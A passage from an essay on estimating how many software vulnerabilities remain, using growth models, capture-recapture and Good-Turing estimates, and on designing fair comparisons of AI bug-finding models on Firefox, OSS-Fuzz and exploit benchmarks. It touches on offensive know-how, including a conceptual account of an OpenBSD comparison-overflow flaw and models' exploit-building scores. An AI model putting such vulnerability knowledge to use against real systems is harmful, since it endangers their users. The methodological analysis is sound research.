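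This doesn't explain Windows NT and Solaris, which Rescorla followed for about seven years. Perhaps their suppliers did less than OpenBSD's developers to find and remove bugs. More people may also have searched them as the internet spread, which would keep the number of discoveries up even as fewer bugs remained. He suggests that wider use could explain why discoveries seemed to increase in some programs' early years.

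The studies also treated related reports differently. Someone who finds a badly written piece of code may report several vulnerabilities in it within a few days. Growth models usually assume that discoveries are independent, so Ozment and Schechter merged such groups. An earlier study by Ozment, *Software Security Growth Modeling*, had applied seven growth models to 54 months of data on OpenBSD 2.2. The models passed his tests only when he left out discoveries that depended on earlier ones. His later paper, *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, argued that most work of this kind is theoretically unsound, partly because it assumes independence.

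This assumption is even less plausible for AI searches. A harness can prompt a model to look for every variant of a flaw it has just found, and Mozilla's engineers sometimes removed a whole class of bugs with one change.

Neither study could adjust for effort, which may matter. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla and found that the number of people committing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. A fall in fixes could therefore mean that fewer vulnerabilities were left, or that fewer people were working on them.

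Lbath and colleagues still call depletion an open question. The two studies are compatible if searching takes many years to deplete vulnerabilities and changes in effort often hide the depletion. The OpenBSD result is the better evidence because it is based on a fixed set of old bugs with carefully checked dates. But it comes from one unusually careful project and from people searching with the tools of that time.

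### When a new AI model arrives

A growth model fitted to past discoveries assumes that people will keep searching in much the same way. In the invented program, the first system found 143 bugs in five weeks, and the Goel-Okumoto curve predicted about four more in the sixth. If a new system that is ten times better on hard bugs takes over for the sixth week, it should find 82 bugs, which is roughly 20 times the prediction for that week and nine times the model's estimate of all the bugs left.

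Firefox went through a change of this kind. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025, so a growth model fitted to those counts would have shown little or no decline. With a flat series, the Jelinski-Moranda estimate of the total can be infinite. The natural forecast for April 2026 was another 20 to 30 fixes, but Mozilla made 423. In the statement that LWN reproduced that month, Mozilla said that a few months earlier computers had been "completely incapable" of finding bugs the way its human experts do. Until then, automated searches had a detection rate close to zero for bugs that only those experts could find.

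Changing only the detection rate in a growth model doesn't solve the problem. If only nine bugs are left, as the earlier fit estimated, no detection rate can produce 82 discoveries. The estimated total number of bugs has to change too, and the data for estimating it come mostly from after the switch.

The new system should find 82 bugs in its first week and 74 in its second. A separate Goel-Okumoto fit to those two counts estimates that about 840 bugs were left when the system arrived, close to the true number of 857. The estimate is good because nearly all the remaining bugs are equally hard for the new system, as the growth model assumes.

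The estimate is also unreliable because random variation could easily change a weekly count by nine. If the second week had produced 83 bugs instead of 74, there would be no decline and the estimate would be infinite, while with 65 it would be about 400. A project would need many weeks of counts under the same conditions to get a reliable figure, and by then it might have switched to another AI model.

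Few people seem to have fitted growth models to data from the AI era, and nobody appears to have published a fit to the 2026 records of Firefox, curl or the CVE list. The closest example is *Qubes OS Security in the Public Record* (2026), a July study of an operating system that isolates a user's tasks from each other. It fitted the Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto models and two S-shaped curves, in which discoveries speed up before they slow down. It also compared the models' yearly forecasts with those from simple rules, such as repeating the previous year's count or averaging the previous three.

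The S-shaped curves fit the data best, but which of them ranked first depended on whether the study counted security advisories or individual vulnerabilities. Because the data is yearly, the 2026 surge could affect at most the last point. The study is a useful test of growth models on recent security data, but it can't show how well they perform when much better AI models arrive.

S-shaped curves can follow a surge in discoveries like that of the AI era, but while discoveries are still accelerating, the data hardly restrict the height at which the curve will level off. Lbath and colleagues avoided this problem in their scenario for the end of the surge only by assuming when the peak would come.

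### Does a higher fitted rate mean a better AI model?

Fitting a growth model before and after a new AI release and comparing the values of b can make progress look like decline. In the invented program, b is 0.57 per week for the old system's five weeks and 0.10 for the new system's first two, although the new system is at least as good on every bug. The old system's rate describes the easy bugs that made up most of its discoveries, while the new system's rate describes the hard bugs it has started to find.

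Using one total for both periods avoids the wrong sign but doesn't recover the actual improvement. With 143 bugs found before the switch and 840 left afterwards, the shared total is 983. Finding 143 of those in five weeks implies a b of about 0.03 for the old system, so b appears to rise roughly 3.3-fold at the switch. The new system is actually ten times better on hard bugs and no better on easy ones. The model also fits the weekly counts poorly. With a b of 0.03, the old system's count would fall by only about 3% each week, but it fell from 72 to 10.

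The discovery rate just before and after a switch is easier to interpret than b. If the old system had continued into the sixth week, it would have found about nine bugs, compared with 82 for the new one. If the code, the harness, the effort and the recording rules stayed the same, a jump that large would be strong evidence that the new AI model finds some of the remaining bugs much more easily. But the ninefold difference wouldn't apply elsewhere. On an untouched copy of the program, the new system would find about 149 bugs in its first week, only twice as many as the old one.

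The effort, harness and AI model used to find bugs in Firefox didn't all stay the same, and a growth model that runs on calendar time would combine the effects of every change into its fitted rate. Using effort instead of time would still not separate the harness's contribution from the AI model's, unless Mozilla changed them at different times.

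## What does it show when two searchers find the same bugs?

Capture-recapture methods can estimate how many bugs a program has from the overlap between the findings of just two searches, whereas a growth model needs a series of searches over time.

Biologists developed these methods to count animals. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later, the biologist catches 80 fish, and 20 are marked. If the second catch is typical of the lake, a quarter of the lake's fish are marked. The biologist marked 100, so the lake should hold about 400.

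Call the sizes of the two catches n₁ and n₂, and the number of marked fish in the second catch m. The marked share of the second catch, m/n₂, should be close to the marked share of the whole lake, n₁/N. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

For software, two searchers work separately on the same snapshot, and nobody fixes any bugs between the searches. The first searcher's list replaces the marks, and m is the number of bugs that both searchers find, called collisions.

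The estimate is unstable when m is small. If the searchers find six and five bugs and share one, it is 30. If they share two, it drops to 15, and if they share none, it is infinite. Chapman's correction for small samples, from 1951, avoids the division by zero:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

It estimates 41 bugs in total if the searchers share none, 20 if they share one and 13 if they share two. These estimates are still far apart, so an estimate based on only one or two shared bugs is unreliable.

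### What the estimate assumes

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate depends on four assumptions.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Closed population: no bugs arrive or leave | Maintainers fix the first searcher's bugs before the second search | Too high |
| Independent searches | The second searcher has read the first one's reports and looks in the same places | Too low |
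| Equal detectability | Both searchers find the same bugs easy | Too low |
| Correct matching | Two reports of one bug look like two different bugs | Too high |

Recognizing the same bug in two reports is harder than recognizing a marked fish. If two searchers each find 72 bugs and share 40, the estimated total is 130. If someone fails to match ten of the shared bugs because the reports describe different crashes, the estimate rises to 173. Errors of this size are realistic, since in the Windows experiments of Kim and colleagues, sorting crashes by call stack split ten known bugs into 20 groups.

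### The estimate of 130 again

The figures of 72, 72 and 40 come from the invented program with 100 easy bugs and 900 hard ones. Each of two equally good systems searches the same unfixed snapshot for a week and should find 72 bugs. They should share 40, nearly all of them easy. The true total is 1,000, but the estimate is:

72 × 72 / 40 ≈ 130

Chapman's version gives 129, with a 95% range of about 112 to 146 by the usual formula. This range accounts only for chance in which bugs each system found, so it can be narrow even if an assumption is badly wrong.

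The Goel-Okumoto model also gave 130 for this program, from two successive searches with fixes in between. After the maintainers fix the first 72 bugs, the second search finds only the 72 − 40 = 32 bugs that the first missed. The model's estimate was 72 / (1 − 32/72). Multiplying the top and bottom by 72 gives 72² / (72 − 32), or 72² / 40, the same as the overlap estimate. Both methods use the same information and treat all bugs as equally easy to find, so when they agree, one doesn't confirm the other.

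We can also calculate the size of the error. For each bug, take the chance that the first system finds it and the chance that the second does. On average, the estimate comes to about:

N × (average first chance × average second chance) / (average of the two chances multiplied together)

Each system has a 7.2% chance of finding a given bug, on average, so the numerator, which is the product of the two systems' average chances, is 0.5%. The chance that both find a given bug averages 4.0%, because both tend to find the easy ones. Dividing 0.5% by 4.0% gives an estimate of about an eighth of the true number of bugs.

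The method can work even when some bugs are easier to find than others. If the second searcher had a 7.2% chance of finding each bug, easy or hard, the two searchers would have only about five bugs in common, and the estimate would be correct. The estimate goes wrong when the bugs that are easy for one searcher also tend to be easy for the other.

The estimate can also be too high if the searchers are too different. In the earlier variant of the program, each system finds a different 100 bugs easy, and the other 800 are hard for both. The two systems should find only one or two of the same bugs, which gives an estimate of about 3,900. So two searches of a program with 1,000 bugs can lead to an estimate of 130 or 3,900, depending on how similar the searchers are.

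### More searches

The statistician Anne Chao found a way to get a minimum from such data. Suppose k searches of one snapshot find D different bugs in all. Let f₁ be the number that exactly one search found and f₂ the number that exactly two found. Chao's estimate is:

D + ((k − 1)/k) × f₁² / (2f₂)

The second term estimates how many bugs no search found. It is right on average if every bug has the same detection rate. If the rates differ, the estimate is too low, because the hardest bugs to find rarely turn up even once. The result is therefore a lower bound, as long as each bug's chance of being found stays the same in every search. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) omits the factor (k − 1)/k from the formula, but the omission makes almost no difference for fuzzers that try millions of inputs.

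Chao's lower-bound formula gives the same answer as Lincoln-Petersen for two searches of equal size, so 130 is correct as a minimum and misleading only as an estimate of the total. More searches by the same system raise the minimum.

| Searches of the snapshot | Different bugs found | Found once | Found twice | Chao's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 104 | 64 | 40 | 130 |
| 4 | 133 | 47 | 33 | 159 |
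| 6 | 152 | 54 | 12 | 250 |
| 10 | 186 | 82 | 4 | about 890 |
| 20 | 263 | 148 | 14 | about 1,000 |

By the tenth search, the system has found nearly every easy bug at least three times. The bugs found only once or twice are then mostly hard ones, so the formula's result now reflects the hard bugs. But the result for ten searches depends heavily on luck. If two bugs had been found twice, rather than four bugs, the minimum would be about 1,700, and if eight had, it would be about 560.

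The estimate becomes accurate here only because the 900 hard bugs are all equally hard to find. In a real program, where detection rates vary more, it would probably stay too low through many more searches. Few people would pay to search old code ten times and mostly find the same bugs, so counts from the field rarely include data from that many searches.

### Inspections with a known number of defects

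Software engineers tested capture-recapture on people before anyone could test it on language models. In an inspection, several reviewers first read the same document or code alone and list its defects, so their lists are separate samples of one fixed text. Eick and colleagues introduced capture-recapture to software engineering in 1992 to estimate how many faults remained in software designs before coding began.

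To check such estimates, researchers need texts whose defects they already know. In 2000, Briand and colleagues compared many capture-recapture models on data from real inspections of such texts. With too few inspectors, no model was accurate enough, and some estimates were far too low. They recommended a model that lets some defects be harder to find than others, used with the jackknife estimator. In its simplest form, the jackknife adds (k − 1)/k × f₁ to the number of defects found, where k is the number of inspectors and f₁ is the number of defects that only one inspector found.

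A 2004 review by Petersson and colleagues covered the first ten years of this research. Most of the evaluations it examined recommended the same model, but it also found that people had little practical experience with the method.

These results support using the method when several inspectors check a short document, but a search of a browser is a much harder case. An inspector can read all of a short document and may find a large share of its defects. In the invented program, each search finds 7% of the 1,000 bugs, and the simple jackknife estimate of the total is 169 after four searches and only about 260 after ten.

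### The chance of finding something new

The same data can give a much better answer to a narrower question, namely how many new bugs one more search should find.

Suppose a system has searched a snapshot five times. If any one of those searches had come last, it would have added only the bugs that no other search found. The average of this number over the five searches is f₁/5. A sixth search should add no more than that on average, since it comes after five others instead of four.

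In the invented program, about 49 bugs turn up exactly once in five searches, so a sixth search should add at most about 10 new ones. The true expected number is 9. The prediction is good even though Chao's minimum is still far below the true total after five searches, because the sixth search will find very few of the hundreds of hard bugs.

This is a version of Good-Turing estimation, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out during the Second World War. With n separate observations, the chance that the next one shows something new is about:

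f₁ / n

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this idea to fuzzing by comparing it to ecology. An ecologist who samples insects in a rain forest finds common species many times and rare ones once or never. A fuzzer samples inputs, and the "species" of an input can be the path it takes through the program or the crash it causes. Böhme hypothesizes that the rare species a fuzzer has found give information about the species it hasn't found.

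Suppose a fuzzer has tried 100 million inputs and has seen 50 paths exactly once. The chance that the next input takes a new path is then about one in two million. If no input has exposed an error so far, the chance that the next one will is at most about the same, since an input that exposed the first error would count as taking a new path.

Böhme tested the estimates on six open-source programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the fuzzer tried more inputs.

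Even if each input has a low chance of exposing an error, a large campaign can include many inputs that do. Böhme imagines a client who wants that chance to be at most one in 100 million. At the time, Google's OSS-Fuzz service was running about 10 trillion inputs a day on more than 50 projects, or up to 200 billion per project. At that rate, the client's limit would allow 2,000 inputs a day that expose an error in each project, though they might all expose the same one.

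Some researchers doubted that any such estimate could be sound. In 1992, John Rushby argued that engineers can test a bridge at a few points because its behavior changes smoothly, but software can behave very differently for two nearly identical inputs. Critics can also construct a program with a faulty branch that random inputs almost never reach. Böhme replies that the statistics don't require smooth behavior or any assumption about how rare a species is, and that typical programs don't resemble these constructed ones.

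I think the reply works for the next random input, because a branch that is almost never reached hardly changes that chance. But an attacker who reads the code and notices the branch can choose an input that reaches it, so we can't infer much from the bound about how safe the program is from that attacker.

The bound also covers only errors that the fuzzer can detect. Böhme notes that a fuzzer may trigger an attack that raises a user's privileges without detecting it. A fuzzer could likewise trigger the access-token flaw in the first section without detecting it, because that flaw caused no crash.

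The bound can also fail when a searcher adapts. Many fuzzers save inputs that reach new code and build later inputs from them. An input that happens to get past a check may expose a new region of the program, suddenly making new discoveries more likely. The argument that treats each search as the last then fails, because the searches are no longer interchangeable. In Böhme's experiments, the resulting bias shrank as the campaigns went on. It could be larger for a language model that learns about a program during a long run, as GPT-6 Sol may have done before its late discoveries in Windows.

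The bound doesn't cover a new kind of searcher. After five weekly searches of the invented program, the bound for the old system was 10 new bugs, but a system ten times better at finding hard bugs should find 82. Similarly, years of fuzzing Firefox without triggering the HTML table flaw showed that fuzzers were unlikely to trigger it the next day, but not that a language model would miss it.

### How often do searchers collide?

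Security researchers have studied collisions mostly because of the debate over whether governments should disclose the vulnerabilities they discover. If collisions are rare, keeping a vulnerability secret does less harm.

The lowest well-known estimate comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart. They had data from a private group that stockpiled zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the vendor doesn't know about) for its own use. Over a typical year, others discovered about 5.7% of such a stockpile. CyberScoop notes that the rate varied with the length of time considered. The share was less than 1% for the first 90 days, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, and 40% over the 14 years of the data.

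Two other studies found higher rates. In 2005, Ozment looked at Microsoft's security bulletins and found that just under 8% of the vulnerabilities had more than one independent finder. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris collected more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, many of them from browsers and Android. They estimated that independent searchers find 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities at least twice within a year. For Android, the share was already about 14% after 60 days.

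These studies counted different things, and both methods miss some collisions. In her presentation of the RAND study, Ablon defines the collision rate as the percentage of vulnerabilities that others independently discover and disclose in a given period, so it leaves out flaws that a second group finds and also keeps secret. Herr, Schneier and Morris relied on duplicate reports to vendors and projects, and those reports usually stop once a fix is out.

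The choice of vulnerabilities probably matters more. In the invented program, a second system should find 40 of the 72 bugs on the first system's list, or 56%, within a week. It has a 7% chance of finding a bug picked at random from the whole program, and a 1% chance of finding any given one of the nine hard bugs on the first list. A stockpile that skilled people have kept for years should contain many hard bugs, since vendors will have fixed most of the easy ones. Chrome and Android attract many searchers, partly because Google pays for reports. The estimates of 5.7% and 15% to 20% could therefore both be right.

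### Duplicate AI reports in 2026

A collision rate also depends on how much others search. If five other systems instead of one search the invented program for a week, together they should find 88% of the first system's bugs, up from 56%, even though the number of bugs in the program hasn't changed. The number of credited finders more than doubled in 2026, so collisions should have become more common even if bugs were still as plentiful.

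The 2026 evidence points in that direction but contains few numbers. Jacob Bachmeyer argued that a model will give similar results to anyone who asks a similar question, and that people should treat a flaw found this way as already public. Replying in April in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Lang (2026) wrote that Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, was receiving duplicate reports from several independent groups using language models. The duplicates arrived within the embargo, the period in which a flaw stays secret while maintainers prepare a fix.

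Similarly, Linux kernel maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as public, according to Lbath and colleagues. The usual practice of giving maintainers about 90 days to prepare a fix, by contrast, depends on the assumption that nobody else will find the flaw in that time.

The most prominent case concerned PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Lbath and colleagues say that three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks. The Hacker News credits Wiz, Calif and OpenAI with finding the two flaws known as PHP2Shell. Either flaw let an attacker without an account run code on a server under the right conditions, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

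The three reports may not all have been new discoveries. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) traces one of the flaws to a 2024 security audit. PHP's security team struggled to agree on a fix, and nobody then knew how to use the flaw to run code, so the work stalled repeatedly. The flaw was still there in 2026 because the team hadn't fixed it, not because it was hard to find. Slow fixes increase the number of collisions because other searchers can still find each unfixed bug.

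Attackers also knew about the flaws early. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17, four days before the fixes and three days before details leaked. The attackers may have found the flaws themselves, which would be another collision, or someone may have told them. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said frontier AI found the problem before attackers did, but the date of the first known attack doesn't show when the attackers found it.

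A single case like this is weak evidence that RAND's rate is out of date. If every vulnerability has a 1% chance of rediscovery in 90 days, or about 0.5% in six weeks, the chance that two more parties find a particular one within six weeks is around one in 90,000. The public list gained 89,749 records between January and October, so chance alone would produce about one such case. This calculation is rough because some bugs are much easier to find than others, which makes triple discoveries more likely. The repeated duplicates at Red Hat are better evidence of a change, though Lang doesn't say how many there were.

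A rise in duplicates could therefore mean that few bugs are left, which would be good news. But duplicates could also rise while many bugs remain, because more people are searching or because the searchers have become more alike.

### Do AI models find the same bugs?

AI searches are likely to overlap more than they would by chance. Developers train their models on much of the same public code and many of the same descriptions of past vulnerabilities. People run the models in similar harnesses, with prompts that list the same types of flaws and point to the same files. Searches by two companies that use the same model are even more alike, although chance still affects which bugs each run finds.

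Some indirect evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several independently written programs do the same job and vote on the answer. This works well only if the programs make different mistakes. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark on which three versions written by language models achieved only 43% of the gain they would have given if their mistakes had been independent, so the mistakes must have coincided often. Writing code differs from searching it for bugs, but a model that tends to make a mistake may also tend to overlook it.

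But the overlap is far from complete. In the Windows experiments, most of the newly discovered flaws were in functions that some other model had inspected without reporting the flaw. After Mythos Preview scanned curl and found one vulnerability, other searchers found dozens more in nearly the same code. Chance and differences in effort may explain part of both results. Published comparisons of models mostly give totals rather than lists of bugs, so outsiders can't calculate how much the models' findings overlap.

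Searching with similar models makes the number of remaining bugs look smaller than it is. Suppose no current model can recognize half of the 900 hard bugs in the invented program. Twenty searches would then give a Chao minimum of about 550 instead of 1,000, and adding more models of the same type wouldn't change it. The estimate would be about right for the bugs those models can find, but it would leave out the other 450, some of which a human expert, a fuzzer or a future model might find in a day.

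A better test would combine searchers that work in different ways, such as a fuzzer, a language model and a human auditor. They are less likely to be good at finding the same bugs, so a large overlap would be better evidence that few bugs remain. A small overlap would be harder to interpret, because searchers that look for different kinds of bugs can make the estimated number of bugs far too high.

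### What an overlap shows about a new model

Comparing the lists of bugs found by an old and a new system can show something that their totals don't. The table gives three week-long searches of the same snapshot of the invented program, which the old system has already searched once. The first search uses the old system again, and the other two each use a different new system.

| System | Bugs found | Also on the old system's list of 72 | Share of that list |
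|---|---|---|---|
| Old system again | 72 | 40 | 56% |
| New system, ten times better on hard bugs only | 149 | 41 | 57% |
| New system, about 5.6 times better on every bug | 149 | 63 | 88% |

The two new systems find equally many bugs, but their overlaps with the old system's list distinguish them. The system that improved only on hard bugs finds hardly more of that list than the old system does when it searches again. The system that improved on everything finds most of the list. It would do much better on a program full of easy bugs, while the other would do much better on a program where earlier searches have removed them.

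When the old system repeats its search, it misses 32 of the bugs it found the first time. The first new system misses 31 of the bugs from that first search, so luck explains its misses. Without the repeated search, they could look like a loss of ability.

The overlap doesn't help show how many times better the new system is overall. If the old system found n₁ bugs and the new one found n₂, with m in common, then the new system found m/n₁ of the old list and the old system found m/n₂ of the new one. Dividing the first share by the second cancels m and leaves n₂/n₁, the ratio of the totals.

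Counts of bugs found in real software usually don't show how much two searchers' findings overlap. Mozilla had fixed most of the bugs Opus 4.6 found by the time Mythos Preview searched Firefox, so the two lists could overlap very little, whatever the models' abilities. When two searchers find the same unfixed bug, the project normally merges their reports into one public record.

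## What would a fair comparison of two models look like?

A planned experiment could preserve information that is lost in counts from the field. Researchers would have an old model and a new one search the same code under the same conditions, and each step of the design would remove one influence on the count.

| Step | Influence it removes |
|---|---|
| Freeze one snapshot of each program | Code churn, and differences in what earlier searchers removed |
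| Give each model its own copy, with no fixes until both have finished | Depletion by the other model |
| Set equal budgets, once in tokens and once in dollars | Effort |
| Run each model in each harness | Harness |
| Have reviewers judge all reports by one rule, without knowing which model wrote them | Recording |
| Repeat each search and publish which runs found each bug | Luck |

### Details that matter

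The snapshots should be newer than both models' training data, and the models should have no internet access. Otherwise the newer model might repeat a bug report published after the older model's training ended. The set should include heavily searched programs as well as neglected ones, since a model that has improved only at finding hard bugs may look only slightly better on code that has rarely been searched. Maintainers can fix the live programs during the experiment because the snapshots stay unchanged.

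Giving two models the same number of tokens is a different test from giving them the same number of dollars, because token prices differ. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) listed Mythos 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens in June. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the newest version cost $8 and $40, so the same money bought 25% more tokens.

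The size of the budget can also change the result. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi points out that Claude Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 on two exploitation benchmarks with a two-hour limit but fell behind with six hours. A comparison at a single budget could therefore make Opus 5 look either about equal or clearly worse, so researchers should publish the counts at several budgets.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two benchmarks that handle the harness differently. ExploitBench runs every model in an identical harness for up to 300 turns, which may favor the model that best suits that harness. ExploitGym runs each model for two hours in the harness its developer recommends, so a better score could come from a better harness. Running every model in every harness avoids both problems.

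Reviewers should judge both models' reports by the same rule, because the choice of rule can make the same reports look perfect or poor. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes all 112 reports from Anthropic's first Firefox search as true positives because each crash was real, but only 22 were vulnerabilities. Reviewers should also be independent of the models, which was not the case when Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on ExploitGym and each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw.

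Researchers can make the comparison more precise by publishing a list of the bugs each model found. Suppose the old model finds 40 bugs and the new one finds 55. From these totals alone, readers would calculate that two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 15% of the time. If the lists show that both models found 30 of the same bugs, then the old model alone found 10 and the new model alone found 25. With equally good models, each of these 35 bugs would be as likely to be on one list as on the other, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would occur only about 2% of the time. This calculation treats discoveries as independent, which they often aren't, so the researchers should also check how much two runs of the same model differ.

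The experiment would be expensive but feasible. Carlini and colleagues put the cost of several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video-processing library, at roughly $10,000. At that price, searching ten programs with two models, two harnesses and three repeats would take 120 searches and cost about $1.2 million, excluding reviewers' pay. OpenAI spent a similar amount on its one search of the Linux kernel.

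### Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz comparisons

Nobody seems to have published a full experiment of this kind, but Anthropic has come fairly close. It regularly runs its models on projects from Google's OSS-Fuzz service and grades the worst crash each model can produce on a five-tier scale. In the test that Carlini and colleagues reported in April, each model got one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points from about 1,000 projects. An entry point is a place where a fuzzer feeds data into a program.

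Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the lowest tier in 150 to 175 cases and the second tier in about 100. Mythos Preview had 595 crashes in those two tiers. It also took full control of ten programs, while the older models took full control of none.

On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos Preview caused 2.2 to 2.4 times as many crashes in the two lowest tiers as either older model. (If the figure for the lowest tier already includes the cases in the second, the ratio is 3.4 to 4.) The ratio between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was about 12 for the Firefox counts. The OSS-Fuzz ratio is much better evidence about the models, because the targets and the number of runs were the same and neither model's findings reduced the other's.

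It still has several defects:

- Anthropic equalized the number of runs, not tokens or dollars, so Mythos Preview may have done more work per run.
- The test counts entry points where a model caused a crash. One bug may be reachable from several of them, so 595 crashes could mean far fewer bugs.
- Anthropic ran the test on its own models and published totals rather than lists.
- Bugs that cause no crash don't count.

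The last defect rules out most logic bugs, such as the access-token flaw in the first section. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of finding such bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best. A fair comparison on logic bugs would depend much more on the reviewers, since no tool can determine whether a report is right.

By June, Anthropic had changed the test. The system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a subset of about 830 entry points with known crashing inputs, from 228 projects. The September card for Mythos 5.1 describes a subset of the same size. The table combines results from the two cards and adds a separate test in which the models had to build exploits from Firefox crashes that Opus 4.6 had found.

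| Model | Any crash, OSS-Fuzz subset | Full control, OSS-Fuzz subset | Working exploits, Firefox test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 0 targets | 8.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 12 targets | 70.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 targets | 88.4% |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 targets | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 targets | 98.0% |

Mythos Preview caused a crash at about 9% of the entry points in April and 77% in June. These scores are not comparable because Anthropic had switched to targets where someone already knew how to cause a crash.

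This test doesn't show that any of the last three models in the table is better than the others at finding crashes, because with 830 targets, chance alone can easily produce a gap of one or two percentage points. But the test may understate progress. If the known crashing inputs came from fuzzers or older models, the subset leaves out programs whose bugs only a newer model could find, which is where newer models should gain the most.

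Differences between models also look smaller when scores are high. Mythos 5's 80.0% is only 1.3 times Opus 4.8's 61.5%, but if every target were equally hard, the formula for the expected count would give detection rates of 1.61 and 0.95 per run, a ratio of 1.7.

### A supplied passage or a whole program?

AISLE's tests, which skeptics of Mythos Preview often cite, gave older and smaller models an easier task than Mythos Preview had. AISLE showed eight models the relevant parts of code containing two bugs that Mythos Preview had found, one in FreeBSD and one in OpenBSD. All eight recognized the FreeBSD bug. One of them cost $0.11 per million tokens, according to flyingpenguin (2026), a critical brief on Anthropic's claims. Only one model fully recovered the OpenBSD bug, although the prompt told the models to consider what happens when sequence numbers wrap around.

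That hint gave away much of the answer. Carlini and colleagues explain that OpenBSD's networking code failed to check the start of a range supplied by the other computer. This is normally harmless. A crash requires the start of the range to be both below one value and above another, which looks impossible. But if an attacker places the start about two billion away from the expected range, the comparison overflows and both conditions hold. Without the hint, a model has to suspect a comparison that works correctly for all ordinary traffic.

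A tester who chooses which passage to show a model has already done most of the searching, even without giving hints. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one is vulnerable. A model flags the vulnerable function 90% of the time, but also flags 5% of the sound ones. If a tester shows it only the vulnerable function, it looks 90% reliable. If it has to check the whole program, it raises about 500 false alarms, and roughly one flag in 550 is right. A test that contains only vulnerable passages can't reveal this, because a model that flags everything would get a perfect score. The flaw may also depend on code in another file, which a tester can include but a model searching the program would have to find.

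AISLE replies that a harness can narrow the search. This is reasonable, since Anthropic's harness does so too. It has a model rank every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs, then starts a separate agent on each promising file. But those agents could read the rest of the program and run it, and most of the files they started from presumably held no serious bug. AISLE later reported that its own harness had found the FreeBSD flaw with cheap models, but it didn't report the same for the OpenBSD flaw.

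The security company Semgrep tried a task of intermediate difficulty. It pointed several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, at the files with the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw, and most attempts failed even when Semgrep named the function. So AISLE's result shows that small models understand some of these bugs once someone has isolated and explained the code. It is weak evidence of how many bugs they would find in a week of searching.

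### Rerunning other models on old code

A better way to test older models is to restore the code from before a fix and let them search without hints. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a May blog post from *I've done some things*, describes a small benchmark of this kind. It uses nine bugs that Mythos had found, with each program restored to the last version before the fix. All nine are believed to be newer than the models' training data. Opus 4.7 checked that a model could recognize each bug when pointed straight at it, and the competing models then searched without hints.

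This controls for memory and for fixes, but the choice of bugs favors Mythos. Every bug is in the set because Mythos found it, so Mythos automatically gets a perfect score, and another model gets no credit for bugs that Mythos missed. Luck makes the bias worse. In the invented program with 1,000 bugs, a system that repeated its own search found only 56% of the bugs it had found the first time. At that rate, a second run of Mythos would find about five of the nine, and a rival that also found five would be just as good. The benchmark therefore needs fresh runs of Mythos, and ideally some bugs that other models found first.

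Using Opus 4.7 to approve the bugs introduces a smaller bias, because it removes any bug that Opus 4.7 can't understand. With nine bugs, only very large differences between models would be clear anyway.

Cisco, a partner in Project Glasswing, may have run a much larger comparison. According to flyingpenguin, it ran six leading models across 1.8 billion lines of code in June and showed that the results didn't depend on Mythos. That could mean that the models found equally many bugs, or only that the others also found plenty. Readers can't tell which unless Cisco publishes each model's budget and a list of its findings.

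### Planted bugs and past bugs

To learn how many bugs a model missed, researchers can plant bugs, as the organizers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge did, or use code with known bugs.

Planted bugs have a known total, and they can't be in the training data if the organizers keep them secret. They can also be used to estimate the number of natural bugs, a method called capture-recapture. Suppose organizers plant 50 bugs and a system finds 40 of them, or 80%. If it also finds 20 natural bugs, the estimate is about 25 natural bugs in total. This estimate assumes that planted and natural bugs are equally hard to find. If the system's chance of finding a natural bug is actually 10%, the estimate should be about 200.

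Planted bugs can easily differ from natural ones. Natural bugs in well-tested software are the ones that reviewers and fuzzers missed, while planted bugs haven't been through years of such testing. Whoever plants the bugs may also use familiar patterns or leave code that looks out of place. A model that is good at spotting textbook mistakes would then do well in the competition but worse at finding natural bugs in a browser.

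Past bugs occurred naturally, but a model may remember them. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux flaws, in a few cases it referred to published instructions for exploiting them. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past flaws, also gives the model a description of each flaw, which makes discovery much easier. In June, Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8% of the flaws in one try, Mythos Preview 83.1% and Opus 4.8 78.1%. All three caused a crash of some kind in more than 95% of the tasks. Epoch AI suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated, partly because its prompt doesn't make clear that only the described flaw counts. Anthropic had dropped the benchmark by September.

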